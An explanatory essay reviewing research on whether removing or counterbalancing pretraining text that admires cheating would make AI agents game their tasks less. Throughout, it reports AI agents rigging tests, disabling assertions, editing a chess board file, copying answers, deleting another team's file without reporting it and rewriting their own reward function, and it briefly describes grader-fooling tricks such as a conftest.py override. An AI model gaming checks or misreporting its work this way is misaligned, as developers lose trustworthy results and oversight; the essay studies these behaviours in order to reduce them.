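# Filtering or Counterbalancing Pretraining Text About Cheating to Make AI Agents Game Their Tasks Less

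## What the proposal is and what it is meant to prevent

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task. It runs commands, edits files and searches the web, choosing each step based on earlier results, often for hours unsupervised. Suppose a developer asks an agent to repair a program that crashes whenever two records share a name, which makes an automatic test fail. The agent can fix the code so that it handles duplicate names. It could instead delete the failing line from the test, or add a special case that returns the right answer only for the test's input. Either shortcut makes the test pass, but the program still crashes on other inputs, and a developer who looks only at the test result may not find out for some time.

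Developers have mostly used better tests, stricter instructions and closer monitoring to stop AI agents from gaming their tasks. A more indirect proposal is to change the pretraining text, from which the model first learns language. That text includes a great deal of human writing that admires cheats, exploits and clever shortcuts. A developer could remove some of it, or keep it and add documents in which agents decline to cheat and explain why. If this works, the agent will game its tasks less often but still know how tests work and how people exploit them.

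### Gaming, and the difference between able and inclined

Gaming means passing a task's check, or scoring well on it, while defeating the task's purpose. The grader is whatever scores the work, which may be a set of tests, a small program, or another model. Reward hacking, a narrower term, means gaming that targets the reward signal in training or that a model learned from that signal. Researchers do not use these terms consistently. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent, which is gaming in the broad sense. Other researchers write "specification gaming" or "cheating".

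Editing the grader is only one way to game a task. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) includes programming tasks in which an agent can rewrite the test files or copy the expected answers into its code. The tasks in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) also let an agent skip a verification step or work out the answer from stray metadata.

All of these definitions depend on somebody's purpose, and evaluators differ on what counts as cheating. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, counts any solution that the evaluator did not intend, whether or not the instructions ruled it out. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), uses a somewhat narrower definition, which requires that the action fall outside the scope of the task or break an explicit rule. Cheating rates from different evaluators are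 therefore hard to compare.

The proposal also needs a distinction between capability, what a model is able to do, and disposition, what it tends to do when it has a choice. An agent too weak to understand a test file will never rig one, but nobody wants to prevent cheating by making agents that weak. The proposal aims to make agents less disposed to game their tasks without making them less capable.

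There is decent evidence that a model's tendency to cheat is separate from its ability to understand or do the task. The evaluator METR reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models that exploited bugs in its scoring code could say that users would not want this, and disavowed cheating when asked, so they had not misunderstood the task. AISI found no clear trend between a model's capability and its rate of attempted cheating on cybersecurity tasks, and attributed the differences between models largely to how developers had trained them.

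Capability still matters, because a stronger agent finds more loopholes. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents ten hours and one processor to train a small model for a benchmark, and forbade them to train on the test questions. Claude Opus 4.6 performed best but also had the most flagged violations, with 12 over 84 runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro came second on performance and had none. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) reviews several such comparisons and calls the results mixed.

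### Where in training the remedies would act

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses by far the most text. The model reads web pages, books and computer code, and learns to predict each next word from the words before it, without a grader. To predict well, it has to learn facts, styles and how different kinds of characters behave, so it starts the later stages with expectations about what an agent in a given situation would do. Those expectations, and the behaviour they produce, are its pretraining prior. Filtering acts on the pretraining documents before the model reads them.

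Many developers then add midtraining, a shorter stage that still uses documents, but selected or synthetic ones, such as additional mathematics, code, or other material they want the model to learn. Counterbalancing can happen during pretraining or midtraining. It requires fewer new documents in midtraining, because the dataset is smaller and each document makes up a larger share of it.

Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant or agent. The model usually imitates example conversations first, then goes through reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the model rigs the test in one attempt and the grader gives it full marks, training reinforces the rigging along with everything else in that attempt.

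In an early public case, reported by TIME in February 2025, Palisade Research had language models try to beat Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any of them. When OpenAI's o1-preview was losing, it edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces. Older models tried such tricks only after the researchers prompted them. The two that needed no prompting, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1, were among the first language models trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

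Both remedies are applied before that stage begins. This is the proposal's obvious weak point, since whatever a model learned from pretraining has to persist through long training that may reward cheating.

### The writing at issue

A lot of the pretraining text about cheating comes from games. Magazines and websites have published cheat codes for decades, and speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the least time, have written extensively about glitches. In *Super Mario World*, a player can corrupt the console's memory through a precise series of moves and jump straight to the closing credits, which speedrunners justifiably treat as a feat.

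Another body of text comes from capture-the-flag security contests, in which players break into deliberately vulnerable software to find a secret string, the flag. Many players publish write-ups afterwards. Most of these don't describe cheating, since breaking in is the assignment, but some recount with relish how the author skipped the puzzle because the organisers had left the flag unprotected.

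Tax and legal writing has the same structure. A guide to the "Double Irish", an arrangement that moved company profits through Irish subsidiaries to places with little or no tax, explains how to satisfy the letter of a statute while defeating its purpose. Advice on beating benchmarks is even closer to an agent's situation. It explains how to climb a machine-learning leaderboard by using repeated submissions to learn about the hidden test set, or how to pick the right option in an exam from the way the examiner phrased the wrong ones.

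Some fiction also portrays cheating favourably. In *Star Trek II*, a trainee officer faces a simulated battle that no one can win, except that the young Kirk reprogrammed the simulation, won, and received a commendation for original thinking. AI research has added more text about cheating. Rogero retells a favourite example from a 2020 DeepMind collection, in which a simulated boat circled forever collecting bonus items instead of finishing its race. DeepMind called such behaviour "the flip side of AI ingenuity" in its title.

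Exploit-celebrating text is writing that presents the cheat as admirable. An excited account of the record run celebrates the *Super Mario World* glitch, while a reference page that lists the memory addresses behind it only explains it. Many documents alternate between the two from paragraph to paragraph, which makes the category hard to apply.

### The two remedies

To filter the training collection, a developer would use a classifier, usually a smaller model, to score every document on how far it presents cheating as admirable, then drop those above some threshold. A low threshold would also remove documents that only explain cheating, including some that a model needs for security work, testing and debugging. Fully testing the idea would also require pretraining a model again from scratch.

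Counterbalancing adds documents to the collection without removing any. The additions would mostly be synthetic, since people have written little about software agents that behave well under temptation. In one document, an agent working on the duplicate-names repair might notice that it could delete the failing line, explain that the developer wants a program that works and would be misled by a passing test, and fix the fault. In another, the test itself might be wrong, and the agent would leave it unchanged and report the problem. These documents would show principled refusal, in which the agent declines an available cheat, gives its reasons, and tells someone. The collection would still include Kirk's story, but that would no longer be its only kind of story about a rigged test.

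A developer could combine the two, and nothing in either prevents anyone from also fixing the tests.

### How often agents game their tasks now

CAISI searched the logs of its own past evaluations for cheating and published the results in late 2025. In one case, much like the repair example, OpenAI's o4-mini had to fix a bug that made an assertion fail. An assertion is a line that halts the program if a condition is false. The bug report suggested removing the duplicate entries that caused the failure, but the model disabled the assertion instead and passed. It passed 5 of 498 tasks in ways like this. In another case, GPT-5 was working on a capture-the-flag challenge when it downloaded a contestant's write-up, searched it for text in the format of a flag, and submitted what it found. Successful cheating was rare on most of CAISI's benchmarks, but attempts were much more common. For instance,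 several models edited the test files but gained nothing, because the scoring system restores those files before grading.

Those logs came from evaluations with other purposes. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) introduces eight settings designed to measure gaming directly, five of which involve no coding.

| Setting | What counts as gaming |
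|---|---|
| Customer service | The agent shares its rating link more often with friendly customers than with rude ones |
| Data entry | One of the articles to summarise is missing, and the agent invents a summary |
| Email assistant | The agent hides an email recommending a rival email assistant more often than a similar email about a Slack assistant |
| Sales | The agent reaches its quota by recording an invalid sale, such as a colleague's |
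| Coding, easy problems | The agent's code passes every test, including one with a wrong expected answer |
| Coding, hard problems | The same, with harder problems |
| Multiple choice, score revealed | The model picks a wrong answer because the prompt says it will score well |
| Multiple choice, choice of action | The model picks a misaligned action that carries a high reward |

Every leading model in the study gamed its tasks at least some of the time in most settings. Grok 4 did so the most and two Claude models the least. The study's comparison of four pairs of open models is more useful for the proposal. In each pair, the later model was made by training the earlier one further, including with reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks. The later model gamed more in all four pairs, with relative increases of 32% to 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in the coding settings and 43%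 in the others.

These figures imply that there was already gaming to reduce before this training began. A rise of 170% means that the earlier model gamed at more than a third of the later rate, and a rise of 32% means it gamed at about three quarters of that rate. But most of the earlier models had already been through some post-training, so not all of that gaming can be attributed to pretraining text. Part of the rise also comes from greater competence. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that the earlier models often got stuck in complicated settings such as data entry, which left them no chance to cheat.

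Newer models vary widely in how often they cheat. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests. For 20 models, it includes the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, gives the rest of the range: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, between 8.0% and 19.5% for Google's Gemini 4 models, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

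The exact figures are uncertain. The error range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, and on CheatBench, a separate benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, the same model cheated at a rate of 11%, the lowest of any model there. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* puts the next model at 39% and Grok at 78%. A capable model can clearly achieve a low rate, at least on some tests, but that rate may still be too high. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan argues that agents get chances to cheat many times a day. An agent that got fifty such chances a day and took 4.1% of them would cheat about twice daily.

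Telling the agent not to cheat is the easiest remedy, but it only partly works. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, ran 22 models on 23 offensive cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With no warning, 37.1% of all passes involved cheating. The harshest warning, which listed the forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the overall tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed tasks by cheating, and in four the warning made the problem worse. To write such a warning, a developer also has to know the likely exploits in advance. AISI considers training models not to cheat the more fundamental fix, but says this may not be easy, given that evaluators reported the behaviour more than a year earlier and it persists.

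## How reading about cheating could make an agent cheat

Changing the pretraining text can reduce gaming only if that text helps cause it. Researchers have suggested several ways that a speedrunner's account of a glitch, for example, could influence what a coding agent later does to a failing test. They disagree about which documents encourage gaming, and so about whether removing admiring accounts of cheats would help.

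### Copying what the text describes

The simplest possibility is that the agent imitates what it has read. A model trained on many accounts of programmers deleting failing tests learns that this is often what happens after a failure, and may do the same in its own work. If agents cheat by imitation, the tone of an account hardly matters, because a disapproving account of a rigged test describes the same events as an admiring one. A filter that removes only admiring accounts would then miss much of the harmful text. The agent's cheats should also resemble the ones in its training data.

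Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, observed such a resemblance, though with demonstrations instead of ordinary prose. Their models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, with the puzzle in one file and the test in another. Before reinforcement learning, some models imitated about 15,600 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, 1.2% of which involved cheating, for instance by altering the test. One of these models, Qwen2.5-7B, ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles, almost always by disabling the test's check. Qwen2.5-3B, which learned to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, left the test alone and instead changed the target to a number it could reach. The two models also differ in size, so training may not explain all of the difference. The share of cheating examples clearly mattered, though, because with the dataset fixed at 2,000 examples, three small models started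 cheating later when 5% of the examples showed cheating than when 10% or 20% did.

Those examples had exactly the format that the models would later use. An article about a memory glitch in *Super Mario World* is much less like a puzzle with an editable test, so imitation alone gives little reason to expect the article to have any effect.

### Acting on claims about AI

A model can also act on a statement from its training text that the prompt doesn't mention, which researchers call out-of-context reasoning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many rewordings of the claim that an AI assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although that training included no examples of German replies.

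By the same mechanism, a claim that AI agents rig their tests could lead an agent to rig its own. It would matter little whether the claim was a boast or a safety researcher's warning. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* calls this general worry "self-fulfilling misalignment". A guide to the Double Irish tax scheme should have no effect, because it makes no claim about AI. If so, filtering admiring stories about people who cheat would target the wrong documents, and adding documents about well-behaved agents would be a sensible remedy.

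### Learning that shortcuts win approval

Human writing about cheating often includes people's reactions to it. In Star Trek, Kirk is commended for reprogramming an unwinnable test, and forums congratulate speedrunners who exploit glitches. To predict such text, a model has to learn that approval tends to follow a clever shortcut. Post-training then pushes the model towards responses that people or graders approve of, and shortcuts may be among the first things it tries. If this is how models learn to cheat, the harm comes from the admiration and a neutral reference page is fairly harmless, so filtering text that celebrates exploits would remove the right material.

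*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) comes closest to testing this. The study used synthetic document training, which trains a model on model-written articles that convey a chosen fact or value. Its 56,000 documents presented reward hacking as acceptable because it helps developers find and patch weaknesses. One retold the story of the boat that circled for bonus items as the start of a successful approach to AI safety. After training on these documents, Llama-3.3-70B went through reinforcement learning on coding problems whose tests were wrong but easy to cheat. In nearly every run, the model learned to cheat within 10 to 15 training steps, sooner and more reliably than in runs without the documents.

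This suggests that reading approval of cheating can make a model quicker to cheat, but the approval may not be the only cause. Jose and Stastny point out that the documents also taught the model facts about the hacks. Separating the two effects would take matched documents that explain the same exploits without the approval.

Separate evidence suggests that a model can pick up an attitude from narration alone. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained Kimi-K2.6 on stories in which a character helped well with spreadsheets while their body language suggested they liked or disliked the work. Nobody in the stories stated a preference. Given a choice between a spreadsheet task and an emotional-support task, the model later chose spreadsheets 66% of the time after the "like" stories and 16% after the "dislike" stories. A model could plausibly absorb a writer's delight in a loophole in the same way, though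 this experiment did not involve cheating.

### Inferring what kind of character the assistant is

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic offer a more general account. They argue that pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. Each training example is then evidence about what the assistant is like. Their evidence includes emergent misalignment, in which narrow training produces broad bad behaviour. For example, models trained to write insecure code have expressed a wish to harm humans. Their explanation is that a person who plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in general.

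If this is right, the effect of a story about cheating depends on who cheats. Post-training selects a helpful assistant, which may come with a habit of rigging tests if pretraining text shows capable, helpful engineers doing so. If only crooks cheat in that text, selecting a helpful character would tend to select against cheating, and removing those stories could even weaken the useful association between cheating and bad character. The account also predicts that an agent that learns to cheat will behave worse in other ways. Marks and colleagues are unsure how completely the account explains what assistants do.

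### The 2025 experiment on documents about reward hacking

In January 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, an early direct test of whether training on documents can change how often a model reward hacks. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two collections of documents about fictional worlds, one where Claude always reward hacks when it gets the chance and one where it never does. The documents discussed reward hacking but didn't demonstrate it.

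The "always" collection contained 149.9 million tokens (words or pieces of words), and the "never" collection contained 92.3 million. The team thinks the difference in size mattered little, since most of the change appeared within the first 59 million tokens. Terms related to reward hacking appeared about equally often in both collections, so differences between the resulting models should come from the claims and not just the topic.

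The team continued training several pretrained models on one collection or the other. The models included a series in several sizes, such as S, L and XL, and a separate Haiku model. The main test used requests that invited gaming. One was for a list of potential political donors, with a statement that only the number of names and their wealth would count. A second model judged each response against a criterion for that request. Some criteria were vague, such as whether a product review used excessive superlatives, which an ordinary model might do anyway. The models also wrote their reasoning in a scratchpad that they were told was hidden from oversight.

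| Measure | No added documents | "Always" documents | "Never" documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL, reward hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| XL, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Haiku, reward hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Haiku, reward-seeking reasoning | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |
| Haiku, attempts to overwrite a test | 0.02% | 0.09% | 0.01% |

In the XL model, the "always" documents nearly doubled reward hacking and the "never" documents cut it by about a quarter. Two sizes were exceptions to this pattern. The "always" documents did not raise reward hacking in the L model, and the team doesn't know why. The "never" documents did not lower it in the S model, but that model had trouble with the test format, and 10–15% of its responses were irrelevant with or without the added documents.

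Reward-seeking reasoning, in which the model discusses in its scratchpad how to get a high reward, rose even after training on the "never" documents. Hu and colleagues suspect this happened because some of those documents contained arguments that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, and so taught the model to think about reward as well as to be honest. Anyone writing counterbalancing documents could make the same mistake.

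For the last row of the table, the team first gave Haiku a short round of reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of its answers. It then gave the model simple Python problems and the grading code, which had a flaw, described in its comments, that let a submission replace the test function. The "always" model tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases and succeeded in 0.03%. No other version succeeded. After the same format training, the "always" documents also increased deception and political sycophancy, meaning answers that match the user's declared politics. The "never" documents reduced sycophancy but had no effect on deception.

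An attempt rate of 0.09% is far lower than the rates at which recent agents cheat when a shortcut is available. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate, 76.1%, and Kimi K2.5 the lowest, 20.8%. The tasks are very different, but the gap still makes it hard to know whether an effect measured in models that almost never cheated on code would be larger or smaller in agents that cheat often.

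More realistic post-training removed much of the effect. This training was either supervised training on example conversations or reinforcement learning for helpful, harmless and honest answers, but never one after the other.

- **Test overwriting** fell to zero, or within error of it, after every method.
- **Deception** returned to its baseline, except that after one variant of the reinforcement learning, deceptive reasoning was at 1.5% instead of 0.1%.
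- **Reward hacking** stayed slightly higher in the "always" models after every method, though some of these differences may be noise. The "never" models still hacked less after reinforcement learning, but supervised training erased their advantage.
- **Reward-seeking reasoning** stayed above its near-zero baseline for both collections, but by less than one percentage point after supervised training and after reinforcement learning with a hidden scratchpad.
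- **Political sycophancy** showed no significant effect after supervised training on Anthropic's production data. Some effect remained in the other cases, without a clear pattern.

Hu and colleagues expect that a normal pipeline, which uses both methods in sequence, would remove more. Models trained on the documents also wrote correct Python functions less often and reached lower final scores in reinforcement learning than models trained without them.

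The result fits out-of-context reasoning best, because the documents made claims about Claude but contained no demonstrations. But the "always" documents also claimed that reward hacking is the most efficient way to get reward, and that Anthropic's training environments are vulnerable to it. A model could have learned from them that cheating works, without learning anything about its own character. The experiment, which was presented as preliminary, can't separate these explanations.

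### Text about people and text about AI

Those documents were about an AI, while the proposal is largely about text in which people cheat. Jose and Stastny's documents were also about AI, as was the text varied in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of 6.9-billion-parameter models. As of December 2026, no published experiment seems to have trained a model on human writing about cheating, or removed such writing, and then measured how much the model gamed its tasks.

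*Story Imprinting* has the closest evidence, because all the characters in its main experiments were human. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories, including 100 in which a helpful character started giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained model gave harmful advice in 16% of its conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9% of its conversations with rude users. In preliminary tests, stories about AIs did not transfer significantly better than stories about people.

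Resemblance to the assistant mattered more. When helpful and dismissive characters had different verbal quirks, a model trained on both adopted the helpful characters' quirk in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' quirk in about 10%. If cheating spreads this way, a courteous tax adviser who helps a client use a loophole is a worse influence than a speedrunner or a starship cadet, even if the adviser never sounds excited about it. But these experiments measured sabotage and quirks, not gaming. Most of them also trained the model to write the stories as replies to a user, and the effect was substantially weaker in a base model when the researchers mixed the stories into data resembling a pretraining corpus.

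Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) give a reason for doubt in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They identified internal features that produce misaligned answers when amplified, then searched a million web pages for the text that activated those features most. Many of the pages were about villains and domination. Some features were related to jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions. These features responded to writing about exploiting restrictions and bypassing constraints, which is similar to text about cheating.

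Training on the human-written pages, lightly reformatted as answers, did not reliably make models misaligned. The highest rate of misalignment was 4.58%, with 32% of answers incoherent. When GPT-4o-mini turned the same pages into new questions and answers, the rate reached 10.42% with far less incoherence. Pairs based on random pages gave 3.96% in the same model, so the subject matter had some effect, but only in a form close to the assistant's own conversations. This is some evidence against a strong effect from ordinary human text, but it isn't decisive, because training a finished assistant on a thousand pages is a poor substitute for pretraining on years of forum posts.

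For Hu and colleagues' result to carry over, a model would have to treat what people do as a guide to what an AI assistant does, which *Story Imprinting* makes plausible. It would also have to apply what it learned from settings where people welcome a trick to settings where they would object. This is less obvious, because a model that can predict both speedrunning forums and code reviews has presumably learned that people react differently to the same ingenuity in each. The effect would also have to survive dilution, because Hu and colleagues put their documents in one block at the end of pretraining, while stories about admired cheats are a small, scattered share of a normal collection.

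However, if models discount fabricated documents, real human writing could have more influence per page than the synthetic documents did. The forum post *Alignment pretraining could backfire* argues that models can recognise fabricated documents and may learn from them differently.

### Tracing gaming back to documents

Researchers could instead start with an agent that games its tasks and look for the documents responsible. Nobody seems to have done this for gaming and pretraining text, but *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) did it for other behaviour, by estimating how much individual training documents contribute to a given output. One of its examples links text about a human to the behaviour of an AI. When an assistant said that it did not want to be shut down, one of the most influential documents for that answer, as *Story Imprinting* recounts,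 was about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

Such tracing is easy to get wrong, especially after reinforcement learning. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) planted a behaviour with a known cause by training a small model to answer one nonsense word with another, partly by giving a bonus to certain early attempts that did so. Standard tracing methods seemed to find the responsible attempts at more than four times the rate of chance. But ranking the training steps by how strongly each one pushed on the model's parameters, without any reference to the nonsense words, did about as well. The methods had mostly detected when the model was learning rather than which attempts taught it the behaviour.

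Retraining was more reliable. In an earlier, closely matched setup, leaving out the responsible attempts reduced the behaviour by 15 to 35 percentage points, while leaving out the same number of random attempts had no effect. The equivalent test for pretraining would be to pretrain a model again without the suspect documents. Vetter and colleagues lacked the compute to add or remove documents this way, so they found only a correlation between documents and features.

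### Gaming without any reading

A sceptic can reply that agents can learn to game tasks without reading about cheating. If an attempt happens to exploit a flaw in the grader, reinforcement learning will strengthen that exploit regardless of what the model has read. The agent that steered a boat in circles to collect bonus items had not been trained on any text. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) notes that researchers explored reward hacking in traditional reinforcement learning before they studied it in language models.

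Language models provide evidence for this view too. Khalifa and colleagues put eight models straight into reinforcement learning, without first training them to imitate examples of cheating, and two learned to cheat. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), a model trained on mathematics problems with a hint in the prompt learned to copy the hint, and failed when the researchers removed or replaced it. A model hardly needs to have read about cheating to copy an answer it can see. Hu and colleagues ran a small reinforcement-learning experiment with a grader that accepted gaming, and reward hacking rose in every model, including the one trained on the "never" documents.

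Cheating can also spread from one task to another during this training. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues that trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks. Some models then rewrote their own reward function without being trained to, though in fewer than 1% of cases. Retraining the models not to game their tasks did not eliminate this behaviour. On the sceptic's view, developers should focus on graders and training tasks, and some already do. In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported renewed efforts to fix or remove training environments that encourage misaligned behaviour.

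The sceptic is right that text isn't necessary for gaming, but this view makes it harder to explain why models differ so much under similar pressure. Six of Khalifa and colleagues' eight models did not learn to cheat from reinforcement learning alone, although the loophole was open to all of them. Most of those six did learn once they had imitated a dataset in which 1.2% of the examples cheated. For *Investigating reward hacking*, EleutherAI built about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Qwen 3 models learned to use the exploits very slowly, if at all, unless prompted to look for them. After training on examples of some exploits, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B used new ones in about 25% of cases without any prompting, while Qwen 3 32B did so in fewer than 5%. With prompting, both found about 35%, so GPT-OSS 20B was more inclined to cheat even though the two models were similarly able to.

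Something earlier in training must account for such differences. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites work by Zhao and colleagues showing that reinforcement learning amplifies behaviours already present after pretraining. Pretraining text could therefore affect how likely a model is to try the cheat that reinforcement learning then reinforces. But these models also differ in size, design and post-training, and none of these experiments connects the difference to stories about admired cheaters.

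Improving what a model reads may only delay cheating if the grader stays broken for long enough. In Jose and Stastny's experiments, the documents approving of cheating made it start sooner and in more runs, but every run that learned to cheat, with or without those documents, was cheating almost all the time by the end.

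## Choosing which text to remove

Different explanations of how pretraining text could lead a model to game its tasks imply removing different text. The proposal assumes that models learn from admiration for exploits, so it targets text that celebrates them.

Most existing filters don't target text about cheating. The developers of Beam, a recent language model, removed sexual content and personal information from their pretraining text, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) audited four well-documented filters: a list of slurs, a list of sexual terms, and two classifiers for toxic or abusive language. These filters select pages by subject or vocabulary, but a writer can express admiration for a cheat in almost any words.

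### Sorting text by stance and content

A developer can sort writing about cheating by the writer's attitude toward the cheating and by how much reusable technique the text contains. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Reusable technique | Sensible decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebration | "Why fix the parser? I hard-coded the three answers, got all green and was home by five." | Some | Remove |
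| Neutral technique | "Pytest loads conftest.py before it runs the tests, so code in that file can change what they report." | A lot | Keep |
| Defensive write-up | "Two entries passed by overwriting the expected outputs. We now store that file on another machine." | A lot | Keep |
| Condemnation | "He had hard-coded the results, and the clinic found out when the doses came out wrong." | Little | Probably keep |
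| Fiction | "Mara rewrote the answer key. The examiner, who had waited years for someone to try, smiled." | Little | Remove if the story rewards the cheat |

A model needs neutral descriptions of techniques and defensive write-ups for testing and security work. Whether fiction celebrates or condemns cheating depends on its plot. Kirk's story celebrates it because he receives a commendation, while a novel in which a student is ruined by rigging an exam is closer to condemning it.

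It is hard to decide whether to remove text that condemns cheating, because a model may learn what the text describes and ignore the disapproval. *Believe It or Not* (2025) trained models on documents that asserted false facts but were clearly marked as false. The markings weakened belief in the most outlandish facts but had little or no effect on plausible ones, even though the models easily recognised the documents as false when asked. An article condemning agents that rig tests could likewise teach a model that agents do this. But it also teaches that people object, which a developer would want the model to know if post-training selects a character for the assistant. I would not remove such articles on this evidence, because it concerns facts rather than attitudes.

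### Why stance is harder to classify than subject

Admiration for cheating is harder to find by keyword than information about pathogens, because a page about pathogens has to name them, while admiration has no vocabulary of its own. The comment "Genius. He deleted the test." is praise on a forum for clever hacks and sarcasm in a code review after an outage. A classifier can distinguish the two only by using the rest of the page, and perhaps information about the site.

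A text can also approve of a cheat without saying so. "New record: 41.2 seconds, credits warp, verified by moderators" contains no praise, but the site lists the glitch as an achievement. Labellers will disagree, too, about whether a trick was a cheat. If a capture-the-flag player writes "the flag was in a public folder, so I never opened the puzzle", whether they cheated depends on what the organisers wanted. A classifier trained on these labels will learn their inconsistencies.

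Some pages both praise cheating and explain how to do it. A student's blog post might say, "The grader checks the output file's date and never its contents. Run the touch command to update the date. I laughed for ten minutes, and then I got an A." The first two sentences would help anyone who debugs graders, and the last is the kind of text the filter is meant to remove.

Sometimes the praise for cheating comes from other people, in the comments under a dry bug report. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) found comment sections on 3.4% of a large sample of web pages. When they simulated adding comments, about 72% survived the step that extracts a page's text. The usual filters score the whole page, so a few admiring comments under a long technical report would hardly change its score.

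### Building the filter

The developer first writes a definition with examples and borderline cases, then has people or a strong model use it to label several thousand pages. Labelling pages by source is quicker, and one of the audited toxicity classifiers was trained this way, on posts from Reddit communities that had been banned for abuse. But if a developer labelled everything from speedrunning forums as celebrating cheating, the classifier might learn to detect video games instead.

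Large models cost too much to run on every page of a pretraining corpus, so a keyword search usually comes first. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), for example, used a language model to list biology terms and sent pages with at least two of them to a trained classifier. Keyword searches are broad, and this one flagged 8.4% of the pretraining documents. A search for cheating that used words like "exploit" and "bypass" would flag much of the security writing on the web, but would miss an account of cheating that says only that a student "got all green" (passed every test).

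The classifier scores each flagged page, and the developer removes those that score above a threshold. Recall is the share of all targets that the filter removes, and precision is the share of removed pages that are targets. A lower threshold removes more pages, which raises recall but usually lowers precision.

### A worked example

Suppose a corpus has 1,000,000 documents, of which 5,000 are targets. The first pass has 90% recall, so it flags 4,500 targets. It also wrongly flags 2% of the other 995,000 documents, or 19,900. A second pass then confirms 95% of the correctly flagged documents and 5% of the wrongly flagged ones.

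| Filter | Targets removed | Innocent pages removed | Precision | Targets left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First pass only | 4,500 | 19,900 | 18% | 500 |
| Both passes | 4,275 | 995 | 81% | 725 |

Innocent pages outnumber targets by 199 to 1, so even a 2% error rate flags many more innocent pages than targets. The second pass restores 18,905 innocent pages but also 225 targets, which lowers recall from 90% to 85.5%.

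These figures are probably optimistic for a stance filter, because the non-target pages that reach the second pass already resemble targets. If the classifier confirmed only 80% of the true hits but also 20% of the false ones, precision would fall to 47% and 1,400 targets would remain in the corpus. If the corpus contained 500 targets instead of 5,000, precision after both passes would be about 30%, even with the original error rates.

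### Anthropic's test on weapons text

Anthropic has tried this kind of filter on a different target. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, set out to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They compared several ways to score a document:

- a small language model trained on labelled examples;
- Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more expensive model, prompted with a written policy on harmful content;
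- a comparison of two models, one of which had been trained or prompted with weapons text, on the reasoning that a document this model predicts unusually well is probably about weapons;
- FastText, a very cheap classifier based on words and word pairs;
- a search for names on a list of dangerous items.

The team had no labelled documents, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless ones by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version of it without the usual refusals wrote the harmful ones by answering questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of weapons-related knowledge. On these documents, the prompted Sonnet had the highest F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) at 0.96, followed by the small trained model at 0.94. The two-pass filter in the worked example would have an F1 score of 0.83.

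Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team used the small model alone, with the list of names, or with Sonnet as a second check. They pretrained pairs of models from scratch, one on unfiltered text and one on filtered text. They drew the filtered text from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of examples.

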